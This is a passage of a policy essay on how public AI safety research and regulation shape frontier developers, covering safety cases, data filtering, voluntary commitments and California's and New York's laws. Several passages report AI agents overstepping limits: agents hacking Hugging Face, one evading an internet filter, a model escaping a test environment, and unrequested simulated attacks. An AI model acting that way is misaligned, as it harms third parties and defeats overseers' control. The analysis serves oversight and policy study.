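Safety cases are much older than UK AISI. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, led to the deaths of 167 people. A public inquiry recommended that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Nuclear operators had already used similar documents. In these industries, a regulator could reject a company's argument.

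In AI, several groups began working on safety cases at about the same time. Clymer and colleagues published a general guide to safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024. That November, UK AISI published its cyberattack template and Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more capable models. Google DeepMind later added reviews of safety cases to its safety framework. In September 2026, OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for training.

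Statements like these can show that a developer says it uses the idea, but not that it got the idea from UK AISI. An engineer at OpenAI could have learned about safety cases from the institute, from Clymer's guide, from a rival company or from an earlier job in aviation. The institute may also have influenced the companies through conversations that neither side recorded. UK AISI's influence is plausible because it worked on the subject early and actively, but it is unproven.

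Details that are unlikely to arise twice by chance would be better evidence. If a developer's safety case broke down its argument in the same unusual way as UK AISI's template, or relied on a test specific to the institute, that would suggest the template was a source. An acknowledgement or a record of meetings would also help. A developer's use of the words "safety case" is weak evidence because the term is so general.

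A safety case for training also needs a different argument from the one in the 2024 template. A company can test a finished model before release and argue that it lacks a dangerous ability, but before training begins there is no finished model to test. The developer has to argue from forecasts, tests of smaller or earlier models, and the controls it will use during training, such as limits on what the model can reach over the internet. UK AISI's template could still help structure the argument, but much of the evidence would have to be new.

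Safety cases mattered in offshore oil partly because an operator could not run a platform without one. An AI developer that writes one voluntarily also judges whether its own argument is convincing. It may still learn something by writing down its assumptions, especially if it shows them to outsiders, but it can go ahead with a launch even if the safety case is weak.

### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

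Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards added after the main training.

The best-known public study is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at UK AISI. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch, removing text related to biological weapons from some of the training data. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

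The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering would have to be combined with other safeguards.

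Because filtering has such a low safety tax, developers seem likely to adopt it without a law, and at least one already had. In its system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI said it had filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its training data. It reused those filters for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, a few days before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Anthropic described its own filtering experiments that month.

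*Deep Ignorance* therefore cannot have caused OpenAI to start filtering. Developers probably know about the study, but this history doesn't support any level of uptake above awareness. Companies may even have influenced the public researchers, with the researchers testing an idea that companies were already using.

Such a study can still be useful to a developer. OpenAI's system card said the company filtered its data, but such a short statement gives little idea of how well filtering withstands a determined attempt to undo it. *Deep Ignorance* measured this publicly, on models that other researchers could examine. It gave companies that had doubted whether filtering was worth the effort a reason to try it, and gave those already filtering a standard for comparison.

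A developer would show uptake by changing its filter after August 2025 and linking the change to the study, or by adopting filtering for the first time. The most interesting candidates would be smaller companies that release open-weight models and cannot afford to train several versions of a model to test a filter. The public research could give them results from an experiment they would never have run themselves.

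### Access depends on the developer

The institutes' testing works well partly because developers cooperate closely. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access, including to private tools and details of safeguards, as necessary for the work. CAISI also depends on such access. Its May 2026 agreements cover models with few or no guardrails, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

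A developer that grants access also influences the test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests and the version of the safeguards that UK AISI tested. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hinder the institute, but an ordinary configuration problem left the most important question unanswered. UK AISI had no power to delay the release until it received a working version.

Private evaluation firms have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the use of independent evaluators, but they can limit these firms' access or stop using them, the Associated Press reported in November 2026 in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

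### Which findings become public

Nearly all the evidence about repairs comes from the companies that made them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details. UK AISI's announcement does the same. CAISI, UK AISI and the two companies agree, but they do not provide four independent accounts.

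OpenAI says it triaged more than a dozen reports from UK AISI. It describes what some of them led to, but not how many it fixed or whether it left any unaddressed. Anthropic lists examples without giving a total. Developers have good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but they could safely publish how many reports they received and how many were still open after 90 days.

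Neither company mentions disputing a finding. Perhaps neither did, since a working demonstration of a flaw is hard to dispute. Disagreements are more likely over whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a release, and companies and institutes tend to keep those discussions private. The absence of public disputes is therefore weak evidence of how often developers reject advice.

Published tests of Chinese models offer limited evidence of what happens without this close cooperation. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the finding in a letter to the US commerce secretary that August and added that the model had since escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. He asked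 what the US government would do about such models and did not mention any fix by Moonshot.

This doesn't prove that Moonshot ignored the finding. But CAISI's work on Chinese models is also meant for American businesses. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the centre for publishing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, so that these businesses could avoid them. Published tests can influence a developer by driving away customers, even if the developer never speaks to the testers.

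### When a public body stops publishing

CAISI has become a less reliable source of public findings. In June 2026 there were reports that the government had told it to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models. Budd wrote to two White House officials that month, asking them to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that design tests. An executive order that month also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

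CAISI was still publishing in July, when its assessment of Kimi K3 came out. Part of Khanna's complaint was that it had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on whether Chinese models repeat government propaganda, although it was supposed to study this and publish where appropriate under the administration's own AI plan. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

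The centre's leadership was unstable over the same period. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could soften or alter the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

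A centre can influence developers without publishing anything. CAISI, for example, could privately report a flaw in a model to its developer, who could then repair it. But without publication, most of the benefit to others is lost, and outsiders have no chance to ask whether the repair worked. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer values the testing.

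### What it would take to show counterfactual change

In all these cases, developers used research that fitted their existing systems and seems to have cost them fairly little. They repaired faults, ran free software, borrowed a format for an argument or filtered data. Anthropic's redesign is the most demanding change on record, but it too improved a safeguard the company had built for its own reasons. None of the cases shows a developer giving up a valuable release because of public research. The cases therefore support the view that companies will voluntarily adopt useful results that cost little, but provide little evidence on whether they will adopt expensive ones.

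There is also no comparison with what the developers would have done alone. OpenAI's own staff were improving its safeguards while UK AISI was testing them, so comparing the safeguards before and after the tests doesn't show how much the tests contributed. Companies that invite testers probably care more about safety to begin with, so comparing them with companies that don't is also misleading.

A developer and an institute could make a better comparison by searching the same unreleased system separately. Suppose, in an invented example, that the company's own team finds 40 flaws and the institute finds 12, of which three appear on both lists. The institute has then found nine flaws that the company missed. The two lists also give a rough estimate of how many flaws exist altogether. Because the company found three of the institute's 12, or a quarter, it has perhaps found a quarter of all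 the flaws. The total would then be about

40 × 12 / 3 = 160.

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both teams will find the obvious flaws, so the true total is probably higher than 160. The teams would also have to keep their lists separate. Anthropic gave the government testers records of weaknesses it already knew about. This was a sensible way to save them time, but it would make this comparison useless.

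Even the nine new flaws might not all count as counterfactual changes, because the company could have found some of them later. The institute could test this by leaving its list with a third party for a month while the company kept searching. If the company found five of the nine by itself, the institute's contribution would be finding the four that the company missed and giving it the chance to repair the other five earlier. The main drawback would be the delay, which would put nobody outside the company at risk if the system had not yet been released.

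## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

A developer would make a repair that takes one day and protects its own customers without having promised to. Promises matter when acting on a research result is expensive, such as when a test shows that a finished model is too dangerous to sell. Without a law, a developer says what it will do about such a result mainly in its safety framework.

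Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company's framework should name a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and a standard that its safeguards must meet once a model reaches that score. They say the company should pause development or release if the safeguards fall short. Public research can supply the test, the score that should cause concern and a way to check the safeguards, but only the company can decide to pause.

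### What companies did about their promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The White House (2023) said the companies would act immediately while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation.

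Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each question, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Results on individual questions varied even more.

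| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion on government, because they had given the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Public researchers depend on this commitment more than any other.

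Companies scored lowest on average on protecting model weights. The paper reports this average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the higher figure cannot be right because eleven companies scored zero and none met all three conditions. Even if the other five had met two each, the average could not exceed 21%. Companies scored highest on watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated. The average was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had little to do. The other half averaged 84%.

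A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and publishing security details could help a thief. High scores are also limited evidence, since the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but companies that join a safety body may be the ones that would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show what they did because of it.

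### What became of the Seoul commitments

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Signatories agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The number of signatories later rose from sixteen to twenty.

By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Writing this document is the easiest part of the commitments, so 60% compliance is not encouraging. However, the companies that did publish include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the most capable models.

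Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

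Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company sets its limit at "severe" risk and decides what counts as severe, a public institute cannot use a test result to show that the company has exceeded it. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

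These grades apply to what companies wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. At that time, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their own compliance.

### What the wording allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework line by line. They sorted its provisions by strength, from actions it allows to actions it requires, and found that it requires no evaluation or safeguard.

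An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of danger. The chief executive appoints the group's members and can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Coggins and colleagues partly base their conclusion on the fact that the framework is only a PDF file, but that would count against any company's voluntary policy. They say the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, but their main evidence is that OpenAI deleted the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in its safety decisions. They also say chief executive Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, but their source dates from May 2024, and OpenAI announced a new committee without him that September.

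The point about competition is stronger. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid a "race to the bottom." The reason for the clause itself seems to be that strict safeguards on a system prevent less harm once a similarly dangerous one is available. That may often be true, but the clause lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else may lower their safeguards.

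Anthropic's framework, the highest-scoring of the twelve, later changed in a similar way. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

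Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The race models discussed earlier give this argument some support, since in Gan's model restraint by one developer achieves far less than restraint by all three. But the change also means that if a public institute showed an Anthropic model was dangerous, whether the company stopped would depend partly on how far ahead of its rivals it was.

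### Pauses that no law required

Both companies stopped valuable work later that year anyway. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

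After its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Six months earlier, it had withdrawn its general promise to pause.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A September Associated Press report linked the same pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

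A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer giving up a valuable release for safety. The loss was smaller than it might have been, because OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra only that month. By late 2026 UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had not stopped building new models for long.

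Incidents are the best explanation for these decisions. Each pause came after agents had escaped their limits, and a company whose agents attack other firms can expect lawsuits and lost customers. Pausing was therefore partly in the companies' own interest.

The evidence that public research influenced developers is weak. The best-known outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, by METR and Redwood Research, appeared on 26 August, after OpenAI had announced its first pause, and both organisations are private. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber safeguards off. It reported on 28 September that in 29% of runs the model had carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the results.

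The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out the same day. UK AISI's tests had found the kind of fault that led OpenAI to hold back the newer model, and the institute may have told OpenAI privately much earlier. But the institute's published result was about a different model, and Reuters' account mentions only OpenAI's internal tests.

Political pressure on the companies was mixed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, according to Axios. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, between OpenAI's two pauses. President Trump, however, vowed never to "stifle" AI. The White House was not asking for pauses, but the companies had reason to fear what Congress and regulators might do after another attack.

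These cases show that developers will give something up after a visible failure. They are weaker evidence that developers would do the same for a danger that appears only in a test, which is the kind public research is most likely to find. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of that, because OpenAI acted on test results for that model before any reported attack by it. But the decision followed more than two months of incidents with OpenAI's other models.

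### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

Before these incidents, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had given agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining models with advanced cyber abilities. Under this system, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

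An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described it as an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

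Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but not to build one like UK AISI's simulated network, which took five months. The order also does not specify what a developer should do if the government finds something alarming. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make a similar 30-day review compulsory, according to MeriTalk.

In September, UK AISI lost its access for 17 days at the White House's request. US agencies were by then reviewing new models themselves. American companies evidently put their own government's request ahead of a voluntary arrangement with the UK, even though both governments were trying to test the same models.

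The second arrangement came from the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

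An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, whereas government testers usually see it shortly before release. An evaluator on site might also have noticed that UK AISI had received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see and whether they can publish without the company's permission to judge whether the companies have kept this pledge.

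The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
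- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord responds to real gaps. Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Its text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

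In early November the administration still had not said how it would monitor what Trump had called "tremendous self-policing", the Associated Press reported. On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would introduce their controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

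The wording on the board committee is looser. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January to review compliance. Nine weeks after the signing, the main visible result was a timetable. The dates still improve on the promises of 2023, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging the auditor's competence will be harder, particularly if the audit begins before the minimum standards exist.

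### Two older promises, one kept and one not

Other industries have used voluntary commitments for long enough to show results. In March 2016, 20 carmakers, which together sold 99% of new cars in America, promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. This system applies the brakes when a crash is about to happen. The carmakers made the commitment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The deadline was September 2022 for almost all cars and light trucks, and September 2025 for heavier pickups and vans.

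The two bodies published each company's progress every year. In the first count, for 2017 models, only four carmakers had made the system standard on more than half of their vehicles. By December 2023 all 20 had fitted it to at least 95% of the lighter vehicles they made in the previous production year, though some were about a year late. The regulator estimated that the voluntary commitment brought the technology to all cars three years sooner than a rule would have.

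The promise was also fairly easy to keep. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. In April 2024 the regulator issued a much stricter rule, which Congress had ordered in 2021. By September 2029 new cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The regulator expected this to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' main trade group, which had supported the voluntary promise, sued to overturn the rule.

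The chemical industry's record is worse. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours. In its first decade the programme required no outside checks, and the association expelled no companies for falling short.

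*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that members had reduced their pollution faster, and some evidence that they had reduced it more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. The comparison was possible only because a federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions.

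In a later study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that the programme had nonetheless cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on people outside the plant. The promise therefore seems to have worked only where it matched the members' interests.

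| Feature | Emergency braking | Responsible Care, first decade | AI accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | A set test and a 95% target | No common target for pollution | Dates for hiring auditors and setting standards |
| Outside check | Yearly public counts for each company | None required | An auditor that each company hires |
| Coverage | 99% of the US market | Association members only | Six companies |
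| Who benefits | Buyers and other road users | Largely neighbours, in the case of pollution | Customers for some risks, the public for others |
| Pressure from law | A regulator able to write a rule | Existing pollution laws, but no penalty for breaking the codes | Possible future laws |

The emergency braking commitment had a precise target, a public count and a cheap technology that buyers wanted. AI shares some of these advantages. A few companies build most of the leading models, which makes the field easier to cover, although the accord does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Customers also want agents that stay within their permissions, so promises about that kind of safety have a fair chance of lasting without enforcement.

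For rarer dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, AI looks more like pollution, because most potential victims are not customers. Researchers also still disagree about how to show that a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker, whereas engineers could measure how much a car slowed down. Public research could help by producing a test precise enough that companies could commit to passing it.

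Developers could already make such a promise by agreeing to fix 95% of the serious faults that UK AISI reports within 90 days of each report, and letting the institute publish each company's figure. That would resemble the braking promise, because the repairs are usually cheap and the institute could count them. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to monitor this way. A company might face that decision only once in several years, with a rival about to release a similar model, so outsiders could not predict its choice from a good record on repairs.

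## Disclosure laws as a link between research and practice

A disclosure law could require every frontier developer to publish how many serious faults it has repaired. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain that such laws rely on a chain of events in which the company reports, someone able to judge the report reads it and does something the company cares about, and the company changes in response.

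A bank can respond to a disclosure by buying from another developer, an investor by selling shares, an engineer by resigning, a legislator by proposing a stricter law, and someone the system has harmed by suing. But few of these readers can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one.

Public research can supply both the measure that companies report and the standard for judging it. Without a common measure, each company can choose the one that makes it look best. A customer who reads that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 cannot tell from this alone whether six hours is good, but the institute's tests of earlier models, some of which failed within minutes, provide a comparison.

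### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious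 crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. Public research bears most directly on seven of them.

| What the framework must describe | What public research can supply |
|---|---|
| How the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Methods, once a standards body or the industry has accepted them |
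| How it sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Tests, and scores that indicate danger |
| How it applies safeguards, and reviews them before release or extensive internal use | Evidence of how well each safeguard works |
| How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Outside testers and shared software |
| How it protects unreleased model weights | Security methods |
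| How it manages risks from its own use of its models | Research on control |

The other three topics are updates to the framework, responses to serious incidents, and internal governance.

The requirement in the first row is the most direct link to research, but it is weak. A company has to describe its approach to standards and best practices, and a sentence saying that it reviews relevant standards might be enough. A new paper from UK AISI is neither a standard nor an industry consensus, so the company does not have to mention it. A standards body could take years to adopt the paper's method.

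With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Customers can therefore see whether independent evaluators tested the model.

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. A developer still chooses what to promise, so the penalty gives it a reason to promise less. It cannot omit a required topic, and it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, though the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

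The law also addresses the worry that disclosure could help attackers. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. If they do, they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as security allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Large developers send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

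Developers must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish annual figures without naming companies, so a bank choosing between two suppliers will not learn which one had the incidents.

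This secrecy protects the public only where the details would be useful to an attacker. A company could publish how many hours its safeguards withstood expert attack without publishing the prompt that eventually worked. Attackers might use the number to find the weakest product, but they would learn little from it about how to break that product.

Employees are often the only people who can check whether a published statement is true. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and normally share those reports with their directors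 every quarter.

### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments then replaced much of the bill's text with language from California.

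Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that New York now also defines large developers by revenue. The main differences concern incident reports and enforcement.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
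| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and, for some provisions, the new office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The New York penalties are those Hochul announced when she signed the bill. Neither state lets private citizens sue for them.

The new office could matter more than the shorter deadline. The law firm Davis Polk says the office is responsible for administering the act and enforcing parts of it. If it hires people who understand evaluations, developers' reports will have at least one regular reader who can tell when they lack substance.

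### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cyber capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this classification should have triggered protections against a model that deceives its overseers or hides its abilities. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

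The group found the alleged breach by comparing two of OpenAI's documents. OpenAI already published both kinds of document voluntarily, so the group could have made the comparison without SB 53, but the law added the possibility of a penalty. The dispute also shows that vague wording can protect a company from that penalty.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation had led to a publicly known penalty by mid-November.

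SB 53 did not cover the best-known incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law would therefore give little help to public researchers who want to learn from near misses.

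OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a disaster and also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, his two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, both of which rest on laws much older than SB 53. He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

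Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

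Bonta alleges in part that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. Such a claim can punish false reassurance, but it also gives companies another reason to say less. Four advocacy groups similarly used public information when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies largely on press reports of incidents, including an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library.

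The risk of lawsuits affects how companies write their reports. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define terms that SB 53 leaves undefined, such as "discover", which determines when the 15-day deadline starts. The advice is sensible, but a report that lawyers write to limit liability may be of little use to an engineer. Companies have less room for careful wording when they report the result of a test specified in advance.

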